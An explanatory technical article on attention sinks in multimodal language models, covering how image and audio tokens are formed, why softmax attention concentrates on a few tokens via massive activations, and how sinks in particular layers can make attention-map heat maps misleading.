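# Attention sinks in late layers and the reading of attention maps in multimodal language models

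## Attention maps, multimodal tokens and attention sinks

A multimodal language model accepts images, video or sound along with text. Like most current language models, it is a Transformer, which processes input as a sequence of small units called tokens, each represented as a list of numbers. It moves information between tokens by attention, a mechanism that gives each token a set of numerical weights over the tokens before it. These weights are easy to extract and to lay over an image as a heat map, called an attention map. Many researchers read the map as a record of which parts of the image the model used to produce a word, but it can highlight parts of the input that had no bearing on the answer, because some tokens, called attention sinks, receive a large share of the attention whatever the image shows and whatever the user asks.

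### From pixels and sound to tokens

Most of these models consist of a visual encoder, a projector and a large language model (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025, *See What You Are Told*). The encoder turns the image into feature vectors, the projector converts those into the kind of vectors the language model uses, and the language model processes them together with the text.

*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how Gemma 3, a Google model, turns an image into visual tokens. Its encoder cuts an image of 896 × 896 pixels into patches of 14 × 14 pixels, which makes a grid of 64 × 64, or 4,096 patches. Averaging over neighbouring patches shrinks the grid to 16 × 16, and a linear projection turns the resulting 256 vectors into visual tokens. Each token then stands for a square of 56 × 56 pixels, so no attention map of Gemma 3 can be finer than that, even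 if it looks smooth in print. In Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), a small two-layer network merges each 2 × 2 block of features into one token, and the number of tokens varies with the size of the image. Qwen3-VL also takes features from three depths of the encoder and adds them to the visual tokens in the first three layers of the language model, so not all of its image information enters with the input tokens.

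After projection the vectors get no special treatment. In the earlier Qwen2.5-VL, as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains, they simply sit in the context like the embedding of any other token. A typical sequence starts with system instructions, continues with the image tokens and the user's question, and ends with whatever the model has generated so far. (One caution about the picture this suggests: the encoder is usually a Transformer too, and its patches exchange information before the language model receives anything. A token from the corner of a photograph may carry something about the middle of it.)

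Attention maps of video also have a time axis. Qwen2.5-VL merges every two consecutive frames when it makes patches (*TimeLens*, 2025), so its attention maps can single out a pair of frames but not one frame. Qwen3-VL puts a text timestamp before each group of video patches.

The Qwen Team's *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar process for sound. The system converts the recording into a spectrogram, a table of how much energy each frequency band holds at each moment. An audio encoder then compresses this into one token for roughly every 160 milliseconds, or about 62 tokens for ten seconds of speech. When a video has a soundtrack, the visual and audio tokens alternate in chunks. According to *Out of Sight, Still in Mind* (2026), Qwen2.5-Omni places each interval's visual tokens before its audio tokens, interval by interval, in one sequence with the text.

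Multimodal models commonly put image and text tokens in a single sequence, but not all do. *MOSS-VL Technical Report* (2026) presents a model that keeps image tokens out of the text sequence. Twelve of its 48 language-model layers take in information from the image through a separate cross-attention step, and the other 36 process only text, so attention maps of the image can be drawn from only those twelve layers.

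### Layers, heads and the softmax

A language model is a stack of layers, often a few dozen. At each layer, every token has a hidden state, the vector that represents it. The layer first uses attention to add information from other tokens, and then a feed-forward network transforms each token separately. Both steps add their result to the hidden state rather than overwriting it, so information added by an early layer can survive to the last layer.

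Attention runs in several heads side by side, each with its own learned matrices. From every token's hidden state a head computes three vectors, a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key sets how much attention the first gives the second. The value is what passes from the second to the first. For a single pair of tokens, the standard formula, which Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, give in matrix form, is

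$$\alpha_{i,j} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{i,j} = 1.$$

Here $q_i$ is the query of token $i$, $k_j$ is the key of token $j$, and $d$ is the number of dimensions in a key. The softmax function produces the attention weight $\alpha_{i,j}$. The head then computes the weighted sum of the values, $\sum_j \alpha_{i,j} v_j$, applies one more learned transformation, and passes the result to token $i$.

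The attention weights for each query have to sum to one. If a query's scores for four tokens are 3, 1, 1 and 1, the first token gets about 71% of the attention and each of the others just under 10%. Lowering all four scores by ten, so that no key matches the query well, leaves the weights exactly the same, because the softmax depends only on the differences between scores. A head therefore cannot reduce its total attention when nothing in the context is relevant, and most explanations of sinks start from this fact.

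The sums run only over token $i$ and the tokens before it, since the model predicts text from left to right and blocks attention to later positions. When the image comes before the question, the image tokens receive nothing from the question, and their keys and values are identical whatever the user asks. Only the queries of the text tokens change. (T5Gemma 2, which passes images and text through an encoder where attention runs in both directions, is an exception.)

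Some recent models lack softmax weights in most of their layers. *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) notes that Qwen3.5 has three Gated DeltaNet layers, which use less compute, for every layer of full attention. In the 32-layer version, that leaves only eight layers with softmax weights to plot as attention maps. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026) describes a Gated DeltaNet layer as compressing the context so far into a running summary of fixed size. In Qwen3.8-Omni's remaining attention layers, a small scoring module first picks blocks of the context, and the softmax runs only over the tokens in those blocks.

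### Making a map and putting it to use

An attention map shows the attention weights from one text token to the image tokens in a chosen layer and head, arranged on the grid of image patches. For a recording, the weights are plotted as a curve over time. The text token may come from the question or the answer. It is often the last token of the prompt, because the model predicts the first word of its answer from that position.

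Most published maps are averages. Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, use a typical recipe. Within one layer they average over all $H$ heads and over the tokens $Q$ of the question, and then divide by the total that the image $I$ receives:

$$a_j = \frac{1}{H|Q|}\sum_{h}\sum_{i \in Q} \alpha^{h}_{i,j}, \qquad r_j = \frac{a_j}{\sum_{j' \in I} a_{j'}}.$$

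The result $r_j$ is the share of the attention to the image that goes to image token $j$. If attention were spread evenly over $n$ image tokens, each would have the uniform share $1/n$, or about 0.4% for Gemma 3's 256 tokens. The division removes information about how much attention the image gets in total, so a layer that gives the image 2% of its attention can produce the same map as one that gives it 60%.

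Zhang and colleagues list several uses of attention maps. Some researchers trace how information about an object travels from image tokens to text, in order to explain an answer. Others prune, discarding the image tokens with the least attention to save computation. Others shift attention in the hope of reducing hallucination, the naming of objects that are not in the picture. Cropping is perhaps the most direct use. *MLLMs Know Where to Look* (2025) uses attention maps and gradients (which measure how sensitive the model's output is to small changes) to find the region a question concerns. It then zooms in on that region so that the model gets the small details at higher resolution. The paper acknowledges that cropping can also lose needed information, because some questions need the whole image.

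If accuracy rises after cropping or holds after pruning, the attention map was good enough for that use, whatever its weights meant. An explanation has no such built-in test, and it needs faithfulness, which is the degree to which it identifies the inputs that determined the output.

A plausible attention map is easy to mistake for a faithful one. Suppose a user asks what colour the fire engine in a photograph is. A model could answer "red" from what it learned about fire engines in text, without using the pixels, and its attention map could still highlight the fire engine. The map would look convincing but give the wrong explanation for the answer.

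The attention formula gives two reasons to doubt attention maps. First, a head multiplies each token's weight by its transformed value, and the size of that product is the token's attention contribution. A map shows only the weights, so it can give a high score to a token whose value is tiny and which adds almost nothing. Second, information can reach the last token indirectly. A word in the question can pick up information from the image in one layer and pass it to the last token several layers later, when the map from the last token to the image may show none of it.

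### The first token of the text

The term "attention sink" comes from work on limiting the memory that language models use. A model that generates text stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens, so the store keeps growing during a long conversation. One way to limit it is to keep only the most recent tokens. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) found that this fails abruptly, as soon as the very first tokens are dropped. Llama-2-13B, an open model from Meta, reached a perplexity of 5,158 on a book-length text when it kept only the 1,024 most recent tokens (lower perplexity means better prediction of the next token). When it kept the first four tokens and the 1,020 most recent, its perplexity was 5.40. Replacing those first four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their meaning hardly mattered.

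Xiao and colleagues ran Llama-2-7B on 256 texts of 4,096 tokens each and measured how much of the last token's attention went to the first token. The share was high in all but the two lowest layers, often more than half. An even spread would have given the first token 1/4,096 of the attention, so half is about two thousand times the even share. The first token received this much even though it was some four thousand positions away and had no particular connection to the word the model was about to predict. Xiao and colleagues called such tokens attention sinks.

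The model performed very badly without the first token, even though that token's content is dispensable. A token can therefore play a part in the computation without carrying information about the input, a distinction that is often overlooked in arguments about sinks in images.

Multimodal models inherit this text sink from the language model inside them. For each model it examines, *Beyond the Sink Token* (2026) identifies the fixed template token before the image that receives the most attention. This is usually the first token in the sequence. Its key is identical across inputs, as expected with left-to-right attention, because nothing before the token varies.

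The general definition of a sink is not fully settled. Su and colleagues, who survey more than 200 studies, hold that a sink must both receive high attention and contribute little to the task. The second condition seems harmless for the first token of a text, but researchers disagree about whether image sinks carry information, and this condition assumes that they do not. It is more cautious to define a sink only by attention, as a token that receives a large share of it regardless of the content or the question. Whether the token also carries information can then be tested separately.

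### The same patches for "knife" and for "cup"

Some image tokens, called visual sinks, behave in the same way inside the language model. *SAGE* (2026) shows one model's attention maps for three prompts at early, middle and final layers. Attention falls on nearly identical regions for all three prompts in the early and final layers, but changes with the prompt in the middle layers.

Visual sinks are in the background only slightly more often than image tokens in general, although people often describe them as background patches. Kang and colleagues measured this in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a widely studied open model. On Pascal-VOC, a collection of photographs with the outlines of objects marked, 90.5% of the model's visual sinks were in the background, compared with 82.9% of all its image tokens. On a second collection, MS-COCO, the figures were 93.7% and 90.5%.

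Attention sinks among the image tokens can be recognized because they stay in the same positions whichever word the map is drawn for. Kang and colleagues drew attention maps of LLaVA-1.5-7B for a single image, one from the word "knife" and one from the word "cup". In both maps, the same few image tokens receive high attention, although they are unrelated to either object. The same tokens also stand out for the other words in the user's instructions and the model's reply. Someone who saw only the map for "knife" could easily invent a reason why those patches mattered to the knife.

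## Why later layers send attention to a few tokens whatever the content

In Llama-2-7B, the first token of a text can receive half of another token's attention from four thousand positions away. An early layer writes a massive activation into the first token's hidden state, later layers preserve it, and normalisation turns it into a key that most queries match. Researchers have traced these steps closely in several text models, partly by disrupting individual steps and observing that the sink weakens. They disagree more about why training produces sinks.

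### How the first token gets a massive activation

A massive activation is an extremely large value in a few fixed dimensions of a token's hidden state, often several orders of magnitude above the ordinary values. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) tracked the largest hidden-state values across the layers of Llama and Qwen models in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*. These values start at ordinary size, jump in one or two early layers, stay almost level through most of the model, and drop back near the end.

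The jump comes from a feed-forward network. In these models the network makes two linear transformations of a token's normalised hidden state $\tilde h$, passes one of them through a nonlinear function, multiplies the two results element by element, and maps the products to an output vector. For the tokens that acquire massive activations, Sun and colleagues found that the nonlinear function changes almost nothing. Each output dimension $k$ is then close to a quadratic function of the input, and in the few dimensions that matter a single direction $s$ dominates it:

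$$\text{output}_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s \cdot \tilde h)^2 .$$

The factor $\lambda_k$ is exceptionally large in those dimensions. The output grows with the square of a token's component along $s$, so a token with ten times the component gets a hundred times the output. The direction $s$ is nearly the same for all the affected dimensions, so their outputs increase together and in fixed proportions. Most tokens have almost no component along $s$ and don't show this increase.

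The first token lines up with $s$ because it has no earlier tokens to attend to. Its attention weight on itself is 1 in every head, so its attention output is the same linear function of its hidden state in every prompt. Training can therefore adjust that function until it pushes any token in first position towards $s$. Sun and colleagues checked this by placing every token in a model's vocabulary at the first position. In seven models, between 98.4% and 99.9% of the tokens acquired massive activations there, but the same tokens rarely did so at later positions. The exceptions were mainly rare characters whose embeddings had barely changed during training. Full stops and line breaks can acquire massive activations later in a text because, in early layers, they attend mostly to themselves and are almost as isolated as a first token.

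*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also traces massive activations to the normalisation and feed-forward weights of one layer. The finer details are still in dispute. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a premise of an earlier 2026 explanation holds for only a few models.

### The text sink starts early

Each layer adds its output to the hidden state, so a huge value stays there until some layer cancels it. Sun and colleagues found that the middle layers add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller in the same dimensions. Near the end, one or a few steps add values about as large as the huge one, with the opposite sign. They count attention and feed-forward steps separately, but the results for five models below are converted to whole layers.

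| Model | Number of layers | Layers that create the massive activation | Layers that cancel it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 32 | 2 | 31 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 4 and 5 | 27 and 28 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 5 | 45 to 48 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 7 | 35 and 36 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | 7 | 40 |

People often speak of attention sinks as something that happens late in a model. For the text sink this is wrong. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that Llama-2-7B's massive activations first appear in the output of layer 2, and that from layer 3 onwards attention falls mostly on the two tokens that have them. Layer 3 is the earliest layer whose attention could respond to them. The pattern is still there in layer 31. It also agrees with the measurements of Xiao and colleagues, who saw a strong sink in the same model in all but the two lowest layers. (Image tokens are a different case,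 and often become sinks only in later layers.)

Some heads attend to the first token even earlier. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a head in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B that attends to the first token by default. No feed-forward network comes before that head, so its sink cannot depend on a massive activation produced by one.

### From a huge hidden state to a key that most queries match

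A layer normalises each hidden state before it computes queries, keys and values. Leaving out a learned scaling factor, the usual method in these models is

$$\tilde h = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert},$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions in the hidden state. Take a token with 4,096 dimensions, of which two hold the value 1,000 and the rest hold 1. Normalisation brings the two large values down to about 45 and the others down to about 0.045. Had all 4,096 values been 1, they would have stayed at 1. The massive activation therefore shrinks everything else in the hidden state by a factor of about 22, including whatever the token had to do with its particular text.

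The large values also keep almost the same proportions from one token to another, so every token with a massive activation has nearly the same normalised vector. Sun and colleagues measured cosine similarities close to 1 between such tokens in Llama-2-7B after the jump, although they had differed before it. The keys computed from this vector are nearly constant too, and within a head they usually occupy only one or two dimensions. The heads with a sink are those whose ordinary queries lie closer to this nearly constant key than to the keys of ordinary tokens.

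Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, measured the ingredients of the score in Llama-3-8B. A dot product depends on the lengths of the two vectors and the angle between them:

$$q_i \cdot k_j = \lVert q_i\rVert\,\lVert k_j\rVert\cos\theta_{i,j}.$$

The first token's high attention score comes from the angle between its key and the query. Its key is much shorter than the average key, even though its hidden state is far longer than the others. For example, a key of half the usual length with a cosine of 0.6 to the query would score three times as high as a key of the usual length with a cosine of 0.1.

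Other tokens' scores also tend to be negative. *House of Cards* (2024) reports that queries have a positive cosine with the keys of tokens that carry massive activations and a negative cosine with the rest. In the models that *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* examines, the sink tokens' scores before the softmax are only slightly positive. A slightly positive score is enough to make a token a sink if the other tokens' scores are well below zero.

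Exponentials turn a moderate difference into a very uneven distribution. Suppose one token has a score, or logit, of 9 and 1,000 other tokens have a logit of 0. Since $e^9$ is about 8,103 and $e^0$ is 1, the token with the logit of 9 gets

$$\frac{8{,}103}{8{,}103 + 1{,}000} = \frac{8{,}103}{9{,}103} \approx 89\%$$

of the attention, and each of the others gets about 0.011%. Logits of 2 and −7 would give the same result. The number of competitors matters as well: with 10,000 other tokens the sink's share falls to 45%, and with 100,000 it falls to 7.5%, unless the gap in scores grows. Gu and colleagues did see their measure of sinks tend to fall as sequences got longer.

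In Llama-3-8B, the first token's value, like its key, is also much shorter than those of other tokens. If the value were a fiftieth of the usual length, a weight of 89% on the first token would contribute about as much as a weight of 2% on an ordinary token. So the text sink can dominate an attention map while making a small attention contribution. Gu and colleagues measured this only for the first token, so it may not hold for every token with high attention.

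### The key as a constant term

Gu and colleagues then tested whether the sink's key works as a bias, meaning a constant term in the attention calculation. They trained small Llama-style models, with about 60 million parameters excluding embeddings, on 5 billion tokens. They counted a head as having a sink on a token if that token received more than 30% of the head's attention on average. In the standard model, 18.2% of heads had a sink on the first token.

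They then gave each head an extra learned key that belonged to no token and had a value of zero. After training, 73.3% of heads had a sink on this key, and none had one on the first token. Validation loss was almost unchanged (3.72, against 3.73 for the standard model). Because the key's value was zero, the large share of attention these heads gave it added nothing to the output. When they added a learned value without a key instead, the sink stayed on the first token.

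Gu and colleagues also tried fixed values other than zero for the added key. As they made the value longer, the sink moved back to the first token. With a fixed value of length 20, only 1.5% of heads still used the added key as a sink, and 25.9% had a sink on the first token. This would be expected if a sink serves to absorb attention with little effect on the output, since a long value would disturb the output whenever a head attended to it.

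The models with an added key and a value of zero had no massive activations, which suggests that sinks can form without them. Sun and colleagues confirmed this at a larger scale, in models of 7 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. Their standard model had a sink in 46.0% of heads, and its largest activation was 3,818. Adding an extra normalisation at the end of each attention and feed-forward step cut the largest activation to 520 and left sinks in 44.7% of heads. Replacing normalisation with a function that squashes each dimension separately cut the largest activation to 153 but raised the share of heads with a sink to 61.0%. Neither change made the model worse at predicting text. In current designs, sinks therefore usually form through massive activations, but training can produce them in another way when those activations are suppressed.

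### The same result by other means in GPT-2

Unlike most Llama-style models, GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding, and each head adds a learned constant vector, the query bias $b$, to every query. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, explain how these additions produce a sink in the version with 124 million parameters. One term in the expanded attention score is the dot product of $b$ with the key of the attended token (leaving aside the key's own bias). This term doesn't depend on which token is attending, so it adds the same amount to a given position's score for every query. In layers 4 to 11, that amount is far larger for the first position than for any other.

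The extra attention to position 1 starts with its position vector. GPT-2's first feed-forward network turns this vector into one with massive values in three dimensions. The key projections of later heads then map those three dimensions onto the direction of the query bias.

Ran-Milo and colleagues tested each step on 300 texts, a mix of prose, mathematics problems and code, cut to 40 tokens each. They measured the average attention from the second half of each text to the first token. If attention were spread evenly, the first token would receive about 3.4%.

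| Change to the model | Attention to the first token |
|---|---|
| No change | 56.3% |
| Set the query bias to zero in every layer | 25.1% |
| Give the first token the position vector of the second | 1.7% |
| Swap the processed position signals of the first two tokens | 3.5% |
| Swap the raw position vectors instead | 55.7% |
| Erase the first token's own embedding | 56.1% |
| Skip all feed-forward networks | 28.3% |
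| Zero the three matching dimensions of the key projection | 36.7% |
| Zero three random dimensions instead | 56.3% |

The sink here depends almost entirely on the first token's position, as the first feed-forward network encodes it, and not on which token it is. Even in GPT-2, this circuit explains only part of the sink, since much of it remains without the query bias. The circuit also can't explain sinks in general. Ran-Milo and colleagues point out that sinks occur in some models without query biases, others without position vectors, and even some without feed-forward networks. Different architectures produce the same pattern in different ways, so a fix aimed at one model's circuit may do nothing in another.

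### A head with nothing relevant to attend to

The most widely held explanation is that a head's attention weights must sum to one, so a head with nothing relevant to attend to still has to put its weight somewhere. Spreading the weight evenly would add an average of unrelated values to the hidden state, while putting it on a token with a tiny value vector adds almost nothing.

Barbero and colleagues examined this in the Gemma 7B head mentioned above. It attends sharply when the preceding token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the special marker that begins every text. The marker's value is the smallest of all the tokens' values, and the apostrophe's is the largest, so the head makes a large change after an apostrophe and almost none the rest of the time. Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, cites a similar head in Llama-2-7B, which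 has varied attention patterns on computer code but attends to the first token on Wikipedia text. These cases are persuasive about the two heads, but on their own they don't show how many other heads work the same way.

Ran-Milo proved a version of the idea for an artificial task. Every sequence starts with a marker that has no content, and one trigger token appears later. At the trigger, the model must output the average of the tokens so far, excluding the marker. At every other position it must output zero. In a model with one softmax attention layer, as the error goes to zero, the attention to the initial marker must approach 100% at all positions except the trigger.

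The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a non-trigger position kept a fixed share of its attention on an ordinary token. That position must output zero, so the value transformation would have to shrink the token's vector almost to nothing. It would have to do this for a range of tokens, including two that differ clearly in one coordinate. But when the trigger comes next, the correct average depends on that coordinate, which the value transformation has nearly erased. The model would then give nearly the same answer for two inputs that require different ones. The non-trigger position must therefore put its attention on the marker.

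Ran-Milo also constructed a model that solves the task without a sink. It uses ReLU attention, in which negative scores become zero and the weights need not sum to one, so a head can give every token a weight of zero. As the theory predicts, small trained models developed strong sinks with softmax attention and none with ReLU attention.

The theorem is weaker for real models than its title may suggest. For a model with several layers, it guarantees only that some layer has a sink at some position. In one of Ran-Milo's four-layer models, a head in the last layer gave the marker almost no attention. The theorem also covers a single task, in which the only safe place for attention is a marker without content. It shows that softmax can force a sink, but it gives little indication of how many sinks in a trained language model are necessary.

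### Keeping tokens from blending together

Barbero and colleagues give another reason, which they call over-mixing. Attention replaces part of each token's hidden state with a weighted average of values from other tokens. After dozens of layers, the tokens may become hard to tell apart. Lee (2025), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*, compares the effect to stirring dollops of paint, which first form swirls and finally a single colour. Attention that goes to a sink with a tiny value mixes little information between tokens.

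The mathematical version of the argument asks how much a small change to token $i$ at the input can alter token $j$ after $L$ layers. Barbero and colleagues derive the upper bound

$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial v_j^{(L)}}{\partial v_i^{(0)}} \right\rVert \;\le\; C^{L} \sum_{\text{paths } i \to j}\; \prod_{\ell=1}^{L} \bar\alpha^{(\ell)} ,$$

where $v$ stands for a token's hidden state and $C$ is a constant of the model. The sum runs over all routes from $i$ to $j$ through other tokens. Each route counts according to the attention weights along it, here written $\bar\alpha$, which add up all heads and include a term for what a token keeps of itself. Weight on the first token is weight taken away from the routes between other tokens. The bound leaves out how a change to the input shifts the attention weights themselves, and being an upper bound it cannot show that a model without sinks must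 over-mix.

The experimental evidence comes from Gemma 7B, where Barbero and colleagues changed one word in a prompt ("greatest" to "best") and tracked the effect on the other tokens' hidden states. When they removed the initial marker, the change spread much further and the attention maps became much smoother. This fits the theory, but Gemma 7B was trained with the marker in place. Removing it can disrupt the model in other ways, as happened when Xiao and colleagues dropped the first tokens from Llama-2-13B, so some of the extra spread may come from general damage.

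The over-mixing explanation also predicts stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. Barbero and colleagues report support for both, and found strong sinks in about 80% of the heads of Llama 3.1 405B, one of Meta's largest open models. But Gu and colleagues compared several model families and saw sinks grow clearly with size in only one. Sun and colleagues varied the maximum context length in training from 256 to 4,096 tokens, and the share of heads with sinks stayed between 42% and 46%.

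Short contexts did matter in the experiments of Sun and colleagues. When they excluded predictions with fewer than 1,024 preceding tokens from the training objective, sinks remained in only 13.0% of heads, and with a cut-off of 2,048, in only 1.2%. They conclude that sinks help some heads concentrate on nearby words by absorbing attention that would otherwise go to distant ones. Both groups therefore think sinks limit what a token takes in from the rest of the text. They disagree about which training conditions make this necessary, and no experiment has yet settled the question.

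### Why the first token in particular

The first token is a convenient place for unneeded attention to go, although in principle any token could serve. The causal mask prevents tokens from attending to later positions, so the first token is the only one that every other token can attend to, and the rest of the text does not affect its hidden state.

Gu and colleagues found sinks on the first token even in a model without any position encoding, where only the mask provides information about order. They also trained models whose attention reached back only a limited number of tokens. In these models, sinks formed on the first token of the text but usually not on the earliest token that a later position could still reach, so being the earliest visible token is evidently not enough to make a token a sink.

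Which token becomes the sink still depends on training. When Gu and colleagues put random tokens in the first two positions of every training sequence, the sink mostly moved to the second position. When they always put the same token in the second or third position, the sink moved there. BERT, an older language model without a causal mask, also has sinks. Su and colleagues list its separator markers among the documented cases. The mask helps explain where sinks form in today's models, but sinks can form without it.

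Feeding a model one repeated token tests this account. Gu and colleagues prove that every copy then has the same hidden state under the common types of position encoding. Every copy therefore has a massive activation, and none stands out. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, the share of heads with a sink on the first token fell from above 90% on random tokens to zero on repeated ones.

### Changing the softmax or gating its output

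If the sum-to-one rule causes sinks, removing it should remove them. Gu and colleagues replaced the softmax with a sigmoid, which gives each score a weight between 0 and 1 regardless of the other scores. The share of heads with a sink fell from 18.2% to 0.4%, and the loss did not rise. When they kept the sigmoid but forced the weights to sum to one again, the share rose to 30.2%. This is probably the cleanest evidence for the softmax explanation, because the two sigmoid models differ only in whether the weights must sum to one. In models with 1 billion parameters, replacing the softmax with a sigmoid without that rule cut the share from 45.1% to 2.5%, though the loss was slightly higher (3.10 against 3.07).

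Gated attention keeps the softmax and adds a control after it. *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the formula for one version:

$$g_h(x) = \sigma(x W_h^{g}), \qquad \text{output of head } h = g_h(x)\cdot \text{head}_h .$$

Here $x$ is the normalised hidden state of the attending token, $W_h^g$ is a learned projection, and the sigmoid $\sigma$ keeps the gate $g_h$ between 0 and 1. A gate near zero switches the head off for that token, so the head no longer needs a sink to do this.

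The idea of placing gates after the attention step comes from *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025), which reports that they removed sinks in models of up to 15 billion parameters, even after training on 3.5 trillion tokens. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reviews its figures. With the gates, attention to the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and the average largest activation fell from about 1,053 to about 94. A single gate shared by all heads still left 30.1% of attention on the first token. Gates applied only to the values, before the attention step, removed the massive activations but not the sinks.

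Sun and colleagues found similar results in their own models. A separate gate for each head, computed from the current hidden state, reduced the share of heads with a sink from 46.0% to 6.4%. A gate computed only from the token's position reduced it to 41.1%, and a constant gate to 41.3%. The large reduction therefore required a gate that responds to context, which supports the view that sinks switch heads on and off according to the input.

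Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks are necessary for learning from long contexts because they limit over-mixing. Yet on RULER, a test of long-context ability, the gated model scored 58.8 at 128,000 tokens and the ungated one 31.7. Long contexts evidently do not require sinks, though they may still require some way to limit mixing, which a gate provides.

Recent designs that use gated attention include *ZetaGPT* (2026), a reference implementation for a small family of language models, and the models in *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models*. It is less certain how far the results carry over to the largest systems in use. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* cautions that the evidence covers models with full softmax attention and contexts of up to 128,000 tokens, and that newly deployed models differ in both respects.

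An attention map of a gated model may mislead even if it has no sink, unless whoever draws it multiplies each head's weights by the gate. The gate acts after the softmax, so it does not appear in the attention weights. A head could put 60% of its attention on a traffic light in a photograph and pass on almost nothing, because its gate for that token is close to zero.

### What is known about the late layers

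The sinks in the late layers of a text model are mostly a continuation of sinks that began much earlier. Direct measurements show that the massive activation persists, and so does the attention to the token that has it. The very last layers are less uniform. In Llama-2-7B, the feed-forward network of layer 31 cancels the massive activation, so layer 32 computes its attention without it. In Qwen3-14B, the attention step of the last layer cancels the massive activation, but only after the model has used it to compute that layer's attention weights. Ran-Milo and colleagues excluded the first three layers and the last layer of GPT-2 from their averages because earlier work had found weaker sinks there.

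None of these studies tests whether late heads attend to a sink because the earlier layers have already collected what the answer needs. This may be true, and it would fit the idea that a sink switches a head off. Barbero and colleagues argue that deeper models need more inactive heads, but they are comparing different models, not the early and late layers of one model. Ran-Milo's theorem does not establish which layer must have the sink, and the best-documented case of a head switching off this way, the apostrophe head, is in the first layer. A strong sink in a late layer is therefore weak evidence that the model has finished using its input. In multimodal models the sink may even help create others, since *Mind the Spike* (2026) reports that blocking an image token's attention to the text token with the massive activation usually stops the image token from developing a massive activation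 of its own.

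## Choosing layers, heads and averages for an attention map

In a model with 36 layers of 32 heads each, a question of 20 tokens produces 36 × 32 × 20 = 23,040 attention maps of the same image. Drawing a heat map from them requires choosing the layers, the heads, the text token whose attention to plot, and a way to average and scale the weights. Each choice can make sinks appear in the heat map, and the choice of layer alone can determine whether the brightest spot is a sink or the object the question asks about.

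### Where visual sinks appear in the stack

Zhang and colleagues followed visual sinks through every layer of ten models, using V\*, a set of high-resolution photographs with questions about small objects. A box marks each target object and covers 0.3% to 0.4% of the image tokens. In each layer's average map, they recorded whether the most-attended image token lay inside the box, which they call localisation. They also recorded how much of the image attention went to visual sinks, which they counted as tokens outside the box with at least 100 times the uniform share.

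In Qwen3-VL-8B, visual sinks appear about halfway through the stack and last until the penultimate layer. The most-attended image token lies on the target in 80% of images at the best layer, around the middle of the stack, but in none at layer 30 of 36, where the sinks receive their largest share of attention. The table gives the same figures for all ten models. The "sink layer" is the one where visual sinks receive the most attention, excluding the first quarter of the stack.

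| Model | Sink layer / number of layers | Localisation at the sink layer | Localisation at the best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 30 / 36 | 0% | 80% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 29 / 36 | 0% | 82% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 27 / 28 | 0% | 75% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 30 / 36 | 14% | 62% |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 7 / 28 | 0% | 69% |
| InternVL3-8B | 13 / 28 | 5% | 76% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 43 / 48 | 0% | 66% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 36 / 42 | 0% | 53% |
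| Gemma-4-E2B | 28 / 35 | 0% | 24% |
| Pixtral-12B | 27 / 40 | 0% | 0% |

Localisation records only which token receives the most attention, so it can be 0% at a layer where the model still attends strongly to the target. A target token with 50 times the uniform share of attention is not counted if a sink has 500 times.

The first five models in the table use Qwen3 as their language model, but their attention patterns don't all change in the same way across layers. InternVL3.5-8B still localises to some extent as its sinks grow. InternVL3.5-2B has a single strongly attended token at layer 7 that no longer stands out by layer 8. In Pixtral-12B, one token at a fixed position in the grid receives the most attention at every layer except the first few, so no layer gives a usable raw map.

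In Gemma 4, the kind of layer matters more than its depth. Most layers use a sliding window, in which a token can attend only to a limited number of recent tokens, and the strong visual sinks appear only in these layers. Localisation happens in the seven or eight layers with full attention. Someone who chose a layer of Gemma-4-12B by depth alone would probably choose a sliding-window layer and get a map of sinks.

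Very early layers are a poor choice in every model. In the first quarter of the stack, localisation is between 0% and 9%, and some tokens already receive more than 100 times the uniform share of attention, even in models with almost no visual sinks in later layers.

### How to find the layers that respond to the question

*SAGE* approaches the same problem by changing the prompt, using three prompts about a photograph with a menu board and a wall clock. Attention changes with the prompt only in the middle layers. There, a prompt about the price of an espresso directs attention to the board, one about the time directs it to the clock, and a request for a description spreads it more widely.

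To put a number on this, *SAGE* takes the 5% of image tokens with the most attention under each prompt. For two prompts with sets $S_1$ and $S_2$, the overlap is

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|S_1 \cap S_2|}{|S_1 \cup S_2|}.$$

LLaVA-1.5 has 576 image tokens, so each set contains about 29. If the sets for two prompts share 20 tokens, the overlap is 20/38, or 53%. A low overlap means the layer responds to the prompt.

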